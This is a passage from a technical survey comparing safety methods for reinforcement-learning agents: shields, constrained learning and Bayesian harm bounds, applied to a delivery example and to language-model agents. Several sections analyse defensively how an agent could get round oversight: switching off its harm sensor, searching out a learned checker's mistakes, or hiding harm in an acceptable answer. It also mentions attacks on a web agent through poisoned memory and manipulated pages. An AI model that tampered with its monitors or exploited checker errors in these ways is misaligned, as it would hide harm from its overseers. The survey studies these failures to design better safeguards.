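The limits in these tasks are so strict that a learner without a model can hardly tell whether it is meeting them. In media streaming, for example, the agent fills a data buffer and may use its fast setting at most 20 times in 40 steps. Over the 625 episodes of training, an agent whose violation probability is exactly at the limit would cause 0.6 violations on average, and one at ten times the limit would cause about six. The shield doesn't need this evidence because it already has the probabilities.

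A designer could also use the same information to build a simulator and train a constrained learner there first, so that all the violations during training would be simulated. The shield would still have the advantage of checking actions at run time, but the comparison of training violations would no longer favour it. That comparison therefore measures the value of the model as much as the value of the shield.

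### A shield with safety rules

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) gave their shield less information. The shield had correct rules for judging the next move, such as never entering a square occupied by a pedestrian, and error-free sensors for the four neighbouring squares, but it had no model of what might happen further ahead.

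Their agent drives through a simulated city by choosing among four *options*, ready-made routines that each take it to the next intersection in one direction. A neural network learns to estimate the probability that an option will be safe from start to finish. The shield multiplies the policy's probability of choosing each option by this estimate, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

This makes dangerous options less likely, but it doesn't limit the risk. In the delivery example, suppose the agent always chooses route B and the shield uses the correct probability that the route is harmless, 95%. The shield multiplies the probability of choosing route B, which is 1, by 0.95 and then divides by 0.95, so the agent still always chooses it. If the policy instead chooses a 10% safe option 99% of the time and a perfectly safe option the other 1%, the shielded agent still takes the dangerous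 option 91% of the time. The method therefore relies on learning to move the policy away from danger.

The experiments used two maps. The larger one has a military zone that is always forbidden, and at school time pedestrians block the shortest route, so the agent has to take a long detour. On the smaller map, the agent has a 30% chance at each step of accidentally repeating its previous move, which makes braking late dangerous.

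Ascari and colleagues counted all violations during training and averaged the count over ten runs. They gave the shielded agent's four options, which are ready-made routines, to a Lagrangian learner, an agent whose reward included a penalty for violations, and an agent with no safety measures. This makes the comparison fairer, because the shielded agent isn't the only one that can use the routines.

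On the larger map, the shielded agent caused 83% fewer violations than the Lagrangian learner, even though it had to learn its safety estimates while learning the task. Both agents solved the task consistently. On the smaller map, the reduction was 80%, and an older shield that looks only one step ahead had four times as many violations as the new one. On the larger map, the older shield had few violations, but its agent never learned to reach the goal.

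With safety estimates learned in advance, the new shield had almost no violations on the larger map and 99% fewer than the Lagrangian learner on the smaller one. The results with estimates learned while the agent acts are a better basis for comparison, because gathering the experience needed to learn them in advance may itself cause harm.

### A shield with a backup controller

For robots and vehicles, engineers often have a simple controller that can keep the machine stable. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall (2026) built a shield around such a controller. The designer also supplies an *invariant set*, a region where the controller can keep the system indefinitely. The shield uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that estimate the uncertainty of each prediction, to learn how the system moves outside that region.

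Before each action, the shield checks whether the backup controller could still rescue the system afterwards:

1. Predict the state after the agent's action, and after each of the next N steps with the backup controller in charge.
2. Around each prediction, draw a region that contains the true state with a very high probability.
3. Allow the action if every region lies within the safe states and the last one lies within the invariant set. Otherwise let the backup controller act.

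The permitted errors add up over an episode. In one task with 1,000 steps and an error of 0.0001 per step, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 0.90. Showing with 99% confidence that an action's risk is below 0.0001 would take about 46,000 random simulations, all of them safe. The shield avoids this by calculating the regions directly, but the calculation assumes that the states are roughly normally distributed and that the learned model's uncertainty estimates are accurate.

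Goodall compared this shield with CPO and Lagrangian PPO on ten tasks, with five runs each. At the end of training, the shielded agent stayed safe in every test. The table gives the average return for seven of the tasks and, for the constrained methods, the measured probability of staying safe in brackets.

| Task | Shield | CPO | Lagrangian PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 200 | 200 (1.00) | 188 (0.91) |
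| Balance it while moving at a set speed | 31 | 152 (0.98) | 171 (0.81) |
| Drive a weak car up a hill | 91 | −30 (0.995) | 73 (0.88) |
| Avoid one awkwardly placed obstacle | 23 | 15 (0.94) | 34 (0.00) |
| Reach a goal, more complex obstacles | 16 | 9 (0.92) | 33 (0.00) |
| Drive along a road below a speed limit | 23 | 23 (0.97) | 23 (0.00) |
| Make a one-legged robot hop | 1,000 | 1,005 (0.98) | 624 (0.00) |

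In the road task, staying safe hardly reduced the reward. In the second pole task, the shielded agent received only a fifth of CPO's reward, and CPO was unsafe only 2% of the time. Whether the shield is worth the lost reward depends on how bad a failure would be.

The result for the hopping robot is less impressive than it looks, because the shield overrode the agent at every step and the backup controller chose every action. The robot earned 1,000 points for staying upright for 1,000 steps and nothing for moving forward. Goodall explains that the result depends heavily on the quality of the backup controller and the size of the invariant set, and that finding a large enough set for such a robot is still an open problem.

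The safety scores come from the end of training and exclude earlier violations. This favours the shield, whose predictions can be wrong early on, when it has little data. Goodall acknowledges that the shield allowed temporary violations early in training. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many violations each method would cause if the agent had to learn in the real world, where a shield should be most useful.

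Goodall also acknowledges that the comparison with CPO and Lagrangian PPO isn't directly fair, because neither had a backup controller. Two other shields had a backup controller and also knew the exact dynamics. Goodall tested them without random disturbances, which they weren't designed to handle. They too were perfectly safe at the end, and one had a return of 65 in the second pole task, about twice that of the new shield. The new shield had the highest return among perfectly safe methods in seven of the ten tasks, including two ties.

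On the first pole task, the agent's underlying policy reached the best possible return more than ten times faster than the constrained learners. Much of this advantage probably comes from the learned model, which lets the agent practise in simulation. A constrained learner could use such a model too. The method is hard to extend to large problems, because the calculations become demanding with more than about 20 state variables.

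### A shield that learns from the same data

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, gave their shield, ProSh, no transition probabilities, safety rules or backup controller in advance. It learns from the agent's experience how much future cost each action would bring if the agent then behaved as safely as possible.

The agent has a budget for expected cost and assigns part of it to each action it might take. If the actions would exceed the budget on average, the shield mixes in the action it estimates to be safest. In the delivery example, suppose one delivery remains, the budget is 0.02 expected harm events, and the shield has learned an estimate of 0.05 for route B. If the agent chooses route B, the shield allows it with a probability of 40% and otherwise sends the agent down route A. The expected harm is then 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02.

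This works only if the estimated cost is right, and the log of twenty harmless uses would again give an estimate of 0. The theorem for ProSh accordingly limits the expected discounted cost to

starting budget + 2γΔ / (1 − γ)

where Δ is the largest error in the estimated costs and γ is the discount factor for costs. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.05 adds about 10. In most of the experiments the limit was itself 10, so such an error would double the cost that the theorem allows.

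The six tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks with safety constraints. In two of them, a robot must run fast without exceeding a speed limit. In the other four, a point-like robot or a small car must circle within boundaries or reach a goal among hazards. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared their method with CPO, FOCOPS (a method related to CPO), a PPO version of Saute RL, and two Lagrangian methods. They trained each method three times and tracked the cost throughout training.

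| Task | Cost of ProSh during training | Reward of ProSh compared with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah, a running robot | always within the limit | higher than CPO, FOCOPS and Saute; similar to one Lagrangian method that was also safe |
| Hopper, a hopping robot | always within the limit | similar to CPO and FOCOPS, which were unsafe; lower than Saute, which was safe |
| Point robot, circling | within the limit after a few steps | similar to CPO and FOCOPS, which were unsafe; higher than Saute |
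| Car, circling | within the limit after a few steps | slightly lower than CPO and FOCOPS, which were unsafe; higher than Saute |
| Point robot, reaching a goal | within the limit on average, but not reliably | lower than CPO and FOCOPS, which were unsafe |
| Car, reaching a goal | within the limit on average, but not reliably | slightly lower than CPO and FOCOPS, which were unsafe |

Only Saute stayed reliably safe in the two goal tasks, but it earned almost no reward. ProSh seems a good compromise between Saute and the less cautious methods. None of the methods started with advance information, so it can't explain the differences in their results, which makes this the fairest of the four comparisons.

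The shield's guarantee is also weakest in this experiment. "Safe" here means an average cost below 5 or 10, whereas the shield with the true probabilities kept the chance of any violation below a limit of 5% or less. In the goal tasks, even the average cost wasn't reliably within its limit. Three runs are too few to show how often training would go wrong.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

The developers of each shield ran its comparison, and Francesco Belardinelli co-wrote three of the four papers. Developers can usually tune their own method more skilfully than competing ones because they know it best, though this doesn't make the results wrong. In the ProSh comparison, the competing methods used the settings that a public software library provides for each task, which at least gave them a reasonable starting point.

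The results for Lagrangian PPO show how much such choices can matter. In Goodall's experiments, it was safe less than 15% of the time in six of the ten tasks. But it seemed to learn the constraint in the experiments with the true probabilities, and Lagrangian methods were the safest overall in the *GUARD* benchmark. Since the multiplier rises while an agent breaks its limit, a safety score of zero at the end of training suggests the limit was too generous, the multiplier rose too slowly, or training was too short. It is probably weaker evidence about Lagrangian methods in general.

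The methods are also designed for different targets. CPO and the Lagrangian methods limit an average cost, but Goodall scores them on the probability of having no violations. An agent that is allowed an average cost of 1 can meet that limit and still have a violation in every episode. To compare the methods properly, an experimenter would have to give the constrained learner a limit that corresponds to the shield's, or run it with several limits and report all the results.

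### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to test a Bayesian harm bound against a constrained or shielded learner. Bengio and colleagues compared guardrails only with one another, and the four shield experiments didn't include a guardrail of this kind. The exploding bandit would be a good first test, because the exact posterior over its 1,024 theories is easy to compute.

To measure how much reward the agent loses through overcaution, the bandit experiment would need a harmless arm with a small reward, like route A in the delivery example. Currently, the episode ends if a guardrail rejects every arm, so the test penalizes caution more severely than most real tasks would.

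Some trials should also use a wrong prior. Suppose 80% of features add to the reward, but the agent believes that each does so with a probability of one half. For an arm with four features, the posterior average at the first step is 0.07, so a guardrail with C = 0.1 accepts the arm, even though its true harm probability averages 0.24. If α is below 1/1,024, the plausible set includes the theory that all the features add to the reward, so the bound is 0.45 and the guardrail rejects the arm. Repeating this with different priors and values of α would show whether any setting protects against a bad prior without rejecting nearly every arm.

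All the methods should start with the same information. A shield that treats each arm separately would need 22 harmless uses of an arm, almost a whole episode, to show with 90% confidence that the arm's harm probability is below 0.1. The Bayesian guardrail learns about several arms from each reward because its model includes the features they share. A shield with confidence intervals for the value of each feature would have the same advantage, and the experiment could then separate the benefit of using shared features from the benefit of the harm bound.

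A constrained learner, by contrast, learns one policy over many episodes. It could learn to avoid arms that resemble ones that have exploded, but it would cause explosions while learning. The experiment should therefore report harm during training separately from harm by the finished policy. It should also include a constrained learner trained in a simulator built from the guardrail's prior, since a designer who can write down the theories can also simulate them.

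Each method has settings that make it more or less cautious: C and α for the guardrail, the cost limit for the constrained learner, and the confidence level and risk limit for the shield. The experimenter could vary these settings and compare the rewards the methods earn when they cause equal amounts of harm. A test with the usual statistical standards needs about 2,300 episodes per method to distinguish a 1% chance of an explosion per episode from a 2% chance. Simulating that many episodes takes little compute, but the learned policies would also need many separate training runs.

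Success in this small bandit wouldn't show that the guardrail works on larger problems. With 30 features instead of ten, there would be about a billion theories, and a learned estimator would probably have to replace the exact calculation. The same experiment could then test whether an agent learns to exploit the estimator's errors, by comparing an agent trained with the guardrail to one that has the guardrail added only after training.

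## What each guarantee covers and how it fails

| Method | What it limits | Confidence | What the designer has to know | During learning | Delivery example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail with a harm bound | harm probability of each action | 1 − δ, for all times together | a set of theories that includes the true one, and a minimum for its prior | yes | rejects route B for ever |
| Constrained reinforcement learning | average cost of an episode | usually none | a cost signal that registers the harm | usually not | always takes route B if it trains on the log |
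| Classical shield | any risk at all | none, because the model counts as true | which outcomes are possible | yes | blocks route B |
| Shield with declared risk | harm probability of a whole run | none, because the model counts as true | the transition probabilities | yes | route B twice a day if p = 0.05 |
| Shield with declared risk and intervals | harm probability of a whole run, under every model in the set | 1 − δ, for one log | the states that matter for safety and which are unsafe | yes, but not while collecting the log | route B on about 72% of days at first |
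| SPIBB | loss of return compared with the baseline | 1 − δ | the baseline, and a log from the same environment | learns from the log alone | no change, or always route B, depending on the threshold |

The methods work with different limits, so the last column doesn't rank them. The guardrail's limit is 0.04 for each delivery, the shields with declared risk have a limit of 0.1 for the day, and SPIBB limits harm only through the reward.

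### How permitted risk adds up

A limit on the probability of harm from each action still lets risk add up. With a limit of 0.1 per action, the chance of at least one harmful event in 25 actions can reach 93%. To keep that chance at 10%, the designer would have to lower the limit to about 0.0042 per action for 25 actions, or about 0.00001 for 10,000 actions.

More confidence in the harm bound doesn't stop risk from accumulating over many actions, because δ covers only the chance that the bound is too low. With δ = 0.05 and a limit of 0.1 per action, the probability of harm over 25 actions is at most 0.05 + 0.93 = 0.98. Reducing δ to one in a million lowers that upper bound only to about 0.93.

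Confidence can also decline over time. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that may be wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.01, this lower bound is 78% after 25 steps and 37% after 100.

A guardrail can limit accumulated risk by adding up the bounds of all the actions it has accepted and rejecting any action that would take the sum over a limit for the whole run. The probability of harm in the run is then at most that limit plus δ. If route B has a bound of 0.05 and the daily limit is 0.1, the delivery agent could use route B twice a day. If 0.1 were the limit for the agent's whole lifetime, it could use route B only twice in total.

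Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, points to another option, which is to approve a system only for a limited period and shut it down unless it passes a new check. A shorter period makes the check easier, but the risks of successive periods still add up.

### A theory nobody listed

The harm bound assumes that the true theory is among those the designer considers. Bengio and colleagues use a fair coin to show what can happen if it isn't. The designer considers only two theories, one that gives heads a probability above one half and one that gives tails that same probability.

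Suppose these probabilities are 0.6 and the priors are equal. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the odds never settle. It takes 144 tosses on average for one side to lead by twelve, which gives one of the two false theories a posterior above 99%. The other theory will later exceed 99% too, and the lead will change infinitely often.

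Suppose that heads means harm, so the true harm probability is 0.5. With α = 0.01, the plausible set contains both theories at first, and the bound is 0.6. Whenever tails lead by twelve or more, the theory that predicts 0.6 drops out and the bound falls to 0.4, which is too low. Large leads become more common with more tosses, and after 1,000 tosses the bound has about a 36% chance of being too low.

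Bayes' rule only compares theories with each other, so even a theory with a posterior of 99% can fit the data badly. To detect this, Ammann recommends a *runtime monitor*, which compares new observations with the model's predictions and switches to a more cautious policy if the two differ too much. For example, a fair coin tossed 1,000 times will land heads about 500 times. Two theories that put the probability of heads at 60% and 40% predict 600 and 400 heads, each with a standard deviation of about 15, so it would be obvious that neither is right.

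A monitor takes much longer to raise an alarm when harm is rare. If the true p is 0.10 and the most dangerous theory in the set has p = 0.05, 100 uses of route B will cause about ten harm events instead of the predicted five. Ten or more would still have a probability of about 3% under the false theory, so the alarm might come only after the tenth accident. The designer can instead add more theories in advance, but this makes the guardrail stricter.

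### A model that doesn't match the world

Heck and colleagues describe a shield's decisions as safe "within the assumed model". If the designer computes the shield for p = 0.05 but p is really 0.15, the proof still holds for the assumed model, but using route B twice carries a 28% chance of harm on a day when the limit is 10%.

Intervals protect the shield against errors in the estimates, as long as the model has the right states and the log comes from the same conditions. For things that are hard to predict, such as human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the model a set of possible behaviours without probabilities. The safety proof then has to hold for every behaviour in the set. The classical shield already treats the environment this way. A larger set is more likely to include what people really do, but it also makes the shield block more actions.

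Another response is to rely less on the model. Ammann describes the *simplex architecture*, which, like Goodall's recovery shield, lets an untrusted controller run only while a trusted backup could still restore safety. The designer needs to verify just a few steps ahead, which limits how far model errors can grow. This suits a van that can brake, but it doesn't help if an action's harm appears months later or can't be reversed.

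### Harms the cost leaves out

A constrained learner limits only the cost it receives, so harm that the cost leaves out has no limit. Suppose an agent drives a van, and its cost counts the impacts that a sensor on the van registers. Among ordinary drivers, those with fewer impacts probably injure fewer people. But if the agent earns more on fast streets and only its impacts are limited, it may learn to choose streets where cyclists swerve and fall without touching the van. Injuries would then rise while the number of impacts stayed low.

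This is an example of Goodhart's law, which Dalrymple and colleagues discuss. A measure that tracks harm well in normal situations can stop doing so once a system optimizes against it. The other methods have the same problem if the designer's harm variable, list of unsafe states or penalty leaves something out.

The designer can add a limit for each kind of harm they think of. The guardrail can also include theories that define harm differently. If one plausible theory defines harm as an impact and another as any injury, the bound uses the higher of the two predicted probabilities. Bengio and colleagues argue that this keeps the system from committing to a wrong interpretation. Someone still has to include the right interpretation among the candidates.

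Learning the specification from human judgements can help, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, don't uniquely determine a person's preferences. They suggest using AI systems to find cases where two candidate specifications give different results, so that people can decide which one they meant.

### An unsafe baseline

SPIBB copies the baseline policy, including any harmful behavior, where logged data is sparse. A pessimistic agent similarly depends on its mentor, and a simplex architecture on its backup controller.

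The usual evidence that a baseline is safe is its record. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The confidence in that claim is only 63%, because a car with exactly that failure rate would still have a 37% chance of covering a million miles without failure. Reaching 95% confidence would take about three million miles without failure. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the record may stop being valid, for example if human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

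A shield can remove the baseline's known dangerous actions. A designer using Thomas and colleagues' test can also require candidate policies to have a higher return than the baseline. But if no candidate passes, the unsafe baseline stays in use, so the designer needs a safe policy to fall back on.

### A record that the agent can change

An agent that can switch off the impact sensor can make every delivery look harmless. Bengio and colleagues argue that a guardrail could prevent this, at least the first time.

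The argument uses the two theories mentioned earlier, one about actual harm and one about recorded harm, which no data can separate while the sensor works. If α is small enough, the plausible set very probably contains both. If the agent then proposes to switch off the sensor, the theory about actual harm gives this action a harm probability of 1, provided it counts tampering itself as harm. The guardrail uses the highest prediction in the set, so it rejects the action. The same reasoning holds at any later time, as long as the sensor hasn't failed before then.

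Once the sensor has failed, whether because the agent broke it or because it wore out, the data favour the wrong theory. Suppose p is 0.05 and the broken sensor never records anything. The theory about actual harm predicts a harm event in the log for 5% of uses, and the theory about recorded harm predicts none. Each use therefore lowers the odds of the theory about actual harm by 5%, which reduces them by a factor of about 100 after 90 uses.

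The other methods respond quite differently to the same opportunity:

- A constrained learner has a reason to tamper. With the sensor off, its measured cost is 0 and it can use route B all day without exceeding the limit.
- A classical shield blocks tampering with certainty if its model includes the state of the sensor and lists "off" as unsafe. It offers no protection against a method of tampering that the model leaves out.
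- SPIBB gives some protection without anyone planning it. If the baseline never switched off the sensor, the log contains no examples, so the action counts as uncertain and the new policy keeps its probability at 0.

Better hardware would help all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues describe sensors that erase their own cryptographic keys when somebody tampers with them. If the sensor had to sign every log entry, a missing signature would show a gap in the record, and nobody would mistake the gap for a harmless delivery.

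### An agent that searches for the checker's mistakes

Suppose a learned checker wrongly accepts one dangerous action in a thousand. How well this error rate protects against harm depends on how many dangerous actions the agent proposes and how it chooses them. If the agent occasionally proposes one at random, the checker will almost always stop it. If the agent tries a thousand different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. An agent rewarded in training for getting its actions accepted may learn which dangerous actions the checker accepts and propose only those.

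The exact harm bound doesn't have this weakness. With probability 1 − δ, it is high enough for every action at once, so there is no exception for the agent to find. The interval shields have the same property. A neural network that approximates the bound loses this property, and Bengio and colleagues note that such networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which somebody constructs inputs to cause errors. A designer could add a safety margin as large as the network's largest error, similar to the one in the theorem for ProSh. But the largest error is far harder to measure than the average error, because it may occur on an action that nobody has tested.

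Every policy update favours actions with a low estimated cost, so a constrained learner keeps selecting actions whose cost it has underestimated. When it tries those actions, it observes their actual cost and corrects many of its errors, but only by causing harm.

The designer should keep the checker's decisions out of the agent's training and limit how often the agent may try again after a rejection. With ten independent attempts instead of a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous action past the checker falls from 63% to about 1%.

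Ammann mentions a stricter measure against an AI that hides something dangerous in an acceptable answer. The checker requires proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so it can't choose a harmful variant. This works for some mathematical problems, but a delivery agent usually has many acceptable plans. It also doesn't help if the specification is wrong, because the only "correct" answer may then be harmful.

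Testing the checker with an automated search for failures is also useful, but it proves less. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and say that strong guarantees need at least level 8, where we know how much remains unchecked after a finite amount of computation. They put probabilistic inference that becomes correct only in the limit at level 6. A guardrail with a learned posterior would probably belong there too, even though it approximates an exact bound that is much stronger.

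### The dispute over guaranteed safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for a quantitative safety guarantee with three parts: a model of the world, a specification of what is acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. Shields and the harm bound fit this pattern. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't replace such a guarantee. As an example, they note that users got around ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation.

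Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules, and that even with such rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. A proof would therefore apply only to a simplified model, and the claim of a 0% failure rate in the physical world would be unfounded.

The last point seems to be partly a misunderstanding. Martinez Suñe replied that the approach requires only a failure rate that somebody can quantify, not a rate of 0%. Ammann adds that a model can be correct without being exact. For instance, it may predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which doesn't require complete data about the starting conditions. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could check whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell, without simulating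 a whole body. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, so getting a guarantee again means being overcautious.

Dalrymple and colleagues give another answer to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that sufficiently accurate models must be possible, because an AI system dangerous enough to threaten humanity must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably. This answer is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover every harmful plan.

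In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds raises a different objection, that the framework only moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. Ammann replies that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world and that this one at least makes them explicit. The delivery example partly supports both views. An interval for p replaces the question of whether route B is safe with the question of whether the twenty logged uses were like the future ones. The new question is easier to investigate, although a proof can't answer it.

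The disagreement is sharpest over indirect harm. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one reader accepts that a programmer could prove a program behaves as intended, but argues that the program might still send a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere. To rule this out, the proof would have to cover every way the rest of the world can break. Omohundro, a co-author of the position paper, answers that engineers should design systems that can be proven safe. For example, a DNA synthesizer could accept only sequences on an approved list. This is realistic, but it protects one machine at a time and relies on human experts to approve each sequence.

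Ammann accepts much of this limitation. The approach suits areas with solid scientific knowledge, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but Ammann doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal specification of safety. In a reply to Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite advanced AI in general to argue that they are necessary. Ammann answers that many narrow applications, especially secure software and infrastructure, would together reduce the danger from advanced AI.

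Hatfield-Dodds also says that runtime monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This seems wrong for the guarantees discussed here, because they all depend on assumptions, and a monitor can show when an assumption has stopped being true.

Two theoretical papers suggest that some of the limits are fundamental. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that safety, trust and general intelligence are incompatible under strict definitions (*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025). They define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, so the result doesn't directly rule out a bound on the probability of harm. Young argues that having a system check the meaning of its own output is an NP-complete problem even in simple forms, so no known method solves every large case quickly (*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*).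 Engineers can sometimes avoid the hard cases by designing simpler systems, as Omohundro proposes.

Hatfield-Dodds calls the whole programme "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. Ammann expects AI assistants to make a demonstration easier, and reports that AI systems' success rate on a benchmark of formal proofs rose from 26% to 63% in about a year. Dickson had already granted that AI would help with proofs, but considers modelling and specification harder. They are also the harder part for the delivery agent, because proving that two uses of route B keep the day within its limit takes one line of arithmetic once p is known, and better theorem provers can't supply p.

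## Use with agents built on language models

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when developers let some of that text run as commands, so it can send emails, edit files, execute code or use other tools. Suppose such an agent takes over the deliveries, writing to customers, booking vans and changing the route-planning software.

The designer can no longer list the states, because the agent's situation includes the whole conversation and everything its tools can reach. Nobody can supply transition probabilities for how a customer will answer an email. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible commands of 20 tokens, so most have never appeared in any log. The designer also describes harm in words, such as "revealing private data", and someone has to judge whether an action fits the description.

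Researchers have adapted all four approaches to agents built on language models, mostly by training a model to stand in for any required part that is missing. Any guarantee then depends on how good that model is.

### Training with a learned cost

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied constrained reinforcement learning to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a *reward model* learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model is trained to score highly on the reward model. Dai and colleagues asked people separately which reply was more helpful and which was more harmful, and also whether each reply was safe in every one of 14 categories of harm.

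The answers about harm train a second model, the *cost model*, which gives each reply a number C that is positive if the reply is harmful and negative if it is harmless. Training uses both the comparisons and the safety labels, treating each label as a comparison with an imaginary reply at C = 0. The modeled probability that a reply is harmful is then 1 / (1 + e^(−C)), which is 0.88 for C = 2.

Dai and colleagues wanted C to be at most 0 for every reply, but reinforcement learning can't easily ensure that. They instead require the average of C to be at most −d, where d is a margin, and adjust a Lagrange multiplier during training, as in a constrained MDP.

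A limit on this average is weaker than the limits on harm events discussed earlier, because C can be negative. If half of all replies have a cost of −2 and the other half a cost of 1, the average is −0.5, which meets the limit for d = 0.5 even though half the replies are harmful.

In practice the method worked much better than that. Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small model far weaker than current ones, in three rounds. From the second round on, they searched for prompts that still produced harmful replies and added them to the training data. On the test prompts, the share of replies that human judges labelled harmful fell from 53% to 2.45%, and the replies also became more helpful. Seven versions trained with a fixed penalty for harm did worse than the one trained with the adjustable multiplier.

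The 2.45% rate was measured on one set of prompts, and no theorem extends it to others. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds misclassified the safety of about one reply in seven. They also tested only single replies. An agent that sends 25 messages in a run, each with an independent 2.45% chance of being harmful, has a 46% chance of sending at least one harmful message. Dai and colleagues recommend adding checks before and after the model replies.

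Several later methods enforce the constraint differently. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the scheme to models that also process images, and updates the logarithm of the multiplier so that the penalty for harm never reaches zero. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) starts from the same constraint but uses a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text.

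The last of these papers also describes HC-RLHF, a 2025 method that replaces the limit on the average with one that holds with high confidence. The method belongs to the same line of work as the test that Thomas and colleagues proposed for new policies. It restores a formal guarantee, but apparently only about the cost model's scores. If the cost model has never learned to recognize a certain kind of harm, a reply that causes it can pass despite the guarantee.

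The designer can even leave out the labels. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024), the designer writes the constraint in ordinary language, and a language model helps predict the cost of the agent's behaviour from it. The method needs no true cost signal in training or evaluation, but without one, nobody can tell when the predictions are wrong.

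### Checking actions against written rules

A shield for a language-model agent can't calculate the risk of an action from transition probabilities. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, check the action against written rules instead:

1. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, extracts rules from policy documents and turns each into a logical formula made of yes-or-no statements, such as "the user has agreed".
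2. When the agent proposes an action, the checker retrieves the rules for that kind of action.
3. It decides whether each statement is true by searching the agent's history or calling other tools.
4. It compares taking the action with doing nothing, and allows the action if the difference in their scores is at least ε.

Each rule has a weight, learned from labelled examples. The score of an option is proportional to e raised to the total weight of the rules it satisfies. Suppose the only rule is "don't delete files unless the user has agreed", with a weight of 2. If the user hasn't agreed, doing nothing satisfies the rule and deleting a file breaks it. Deleting then scores 0.12 and doing nothing scores 0.88, a difference of −0.76. If the user has agreed, both options score 0.5 and the difference is 0. With ε = −0.1, the checker blocks the deletion in the first case and allows it in the second.

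Chen and colleagues call these scores probabilities and write that the comparison guarantees the safety of a sequence of actions. The claim of a guarantee seems too strong. The score of 0.12 reflects the weight of a rule and doesn't measure how often deleting the file causes harm, which might be almost always or almost never. The formal part of the check shows only that an action obeys the extracted rules if the statements have the right truth values.

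To measure errors, the researchers attacked a web agent by planting misleading examples in its memory and by manipulating the web pages it visited. The table compares their checker with a baseline in which GPT-4o receives the whole policy in a single prompt and returns a verdict.

| Checker and attack | Correct verdicts | False alarms | Violated rules found | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
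| Single prompt, memory | 73.3% | 7.6% | 31.5% | 6.3 |
| ShieldAgent, memory | 90.4% | 5.6% | 87.5% | 31.1 |
| Single prompt, web pages | 75.8% | 6.6% | 31.5% | 6.7 |
| ShieldAgent, web pages | 91.7% | 4.0% | 92.7% | 33.8 |

The table doesn't give the share of unsafe runs that the checker missed. If half the runs in each test were unsafe, as the dataset's design suggests, ShieldAgent missed about 13% of them and the single prompt missed more than 40%.

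In ordinary use, unsafe runs should be much rarer. If one run in a thousand is unsafe, a checker with these error rates gives about 55 false alarms for every real one. A person who has to review every alarm may soon stop reading carefully.

Chen and colleagues also let the checker give feedback while an agent worked. The share of completed tasks that complied with the policy rose from 47% to 65% on a shopping site and from 23% to 51% on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. This is a large improvement, but almost half the completed GitLab tasks still broke a rule. A check that takes half a minute is too slow for a vehicle, though it may be acceptable for an agent that drafts emails.

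### Predicting where a run is heading

Some dangers build up over several steps that each look harmless. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that turns on the stove and then leaves the kitchen to fetch a parcel. No single action breaks a rule, but the risk of fire grows while the robot is away.

One monitor uses a probabilistic model of the agent's behaviour. Experts choose yes-or-no properties that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on. Each combination of answers is one symbolic state, and the experts mark the unsafe ones. The monitor estimates the probability of each transition between states from its frequency in recorded runs, adding a small amount for transitions that are possible but rare or missing. While the agent works, the monitor calculates the probability that the run will stay safe and intervenes if it falls below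 a threshold.

This approach is closer to the earlier shields than a rule checker is, and it keeps part of their guarantee. Wang and colleagues analyse how many recorded transitions the monitor needs for its probabilities to be accurate with a given confidence. In their stove example, 31 of 184 transitions from one state (17%) led to the stove being on. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true probability is within 9 percentage points of this figure with 90% confidence.

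The guarantee also assumes that the symbolic state contains everything that affects what happens next and that the agent behaves as it did in the recordings. A new version of the language model could make the recordings out of date, because the model used for the guarantee describes the agent and its environment together. A shield's model describes only the environment, so it stays valid when the agent changes.

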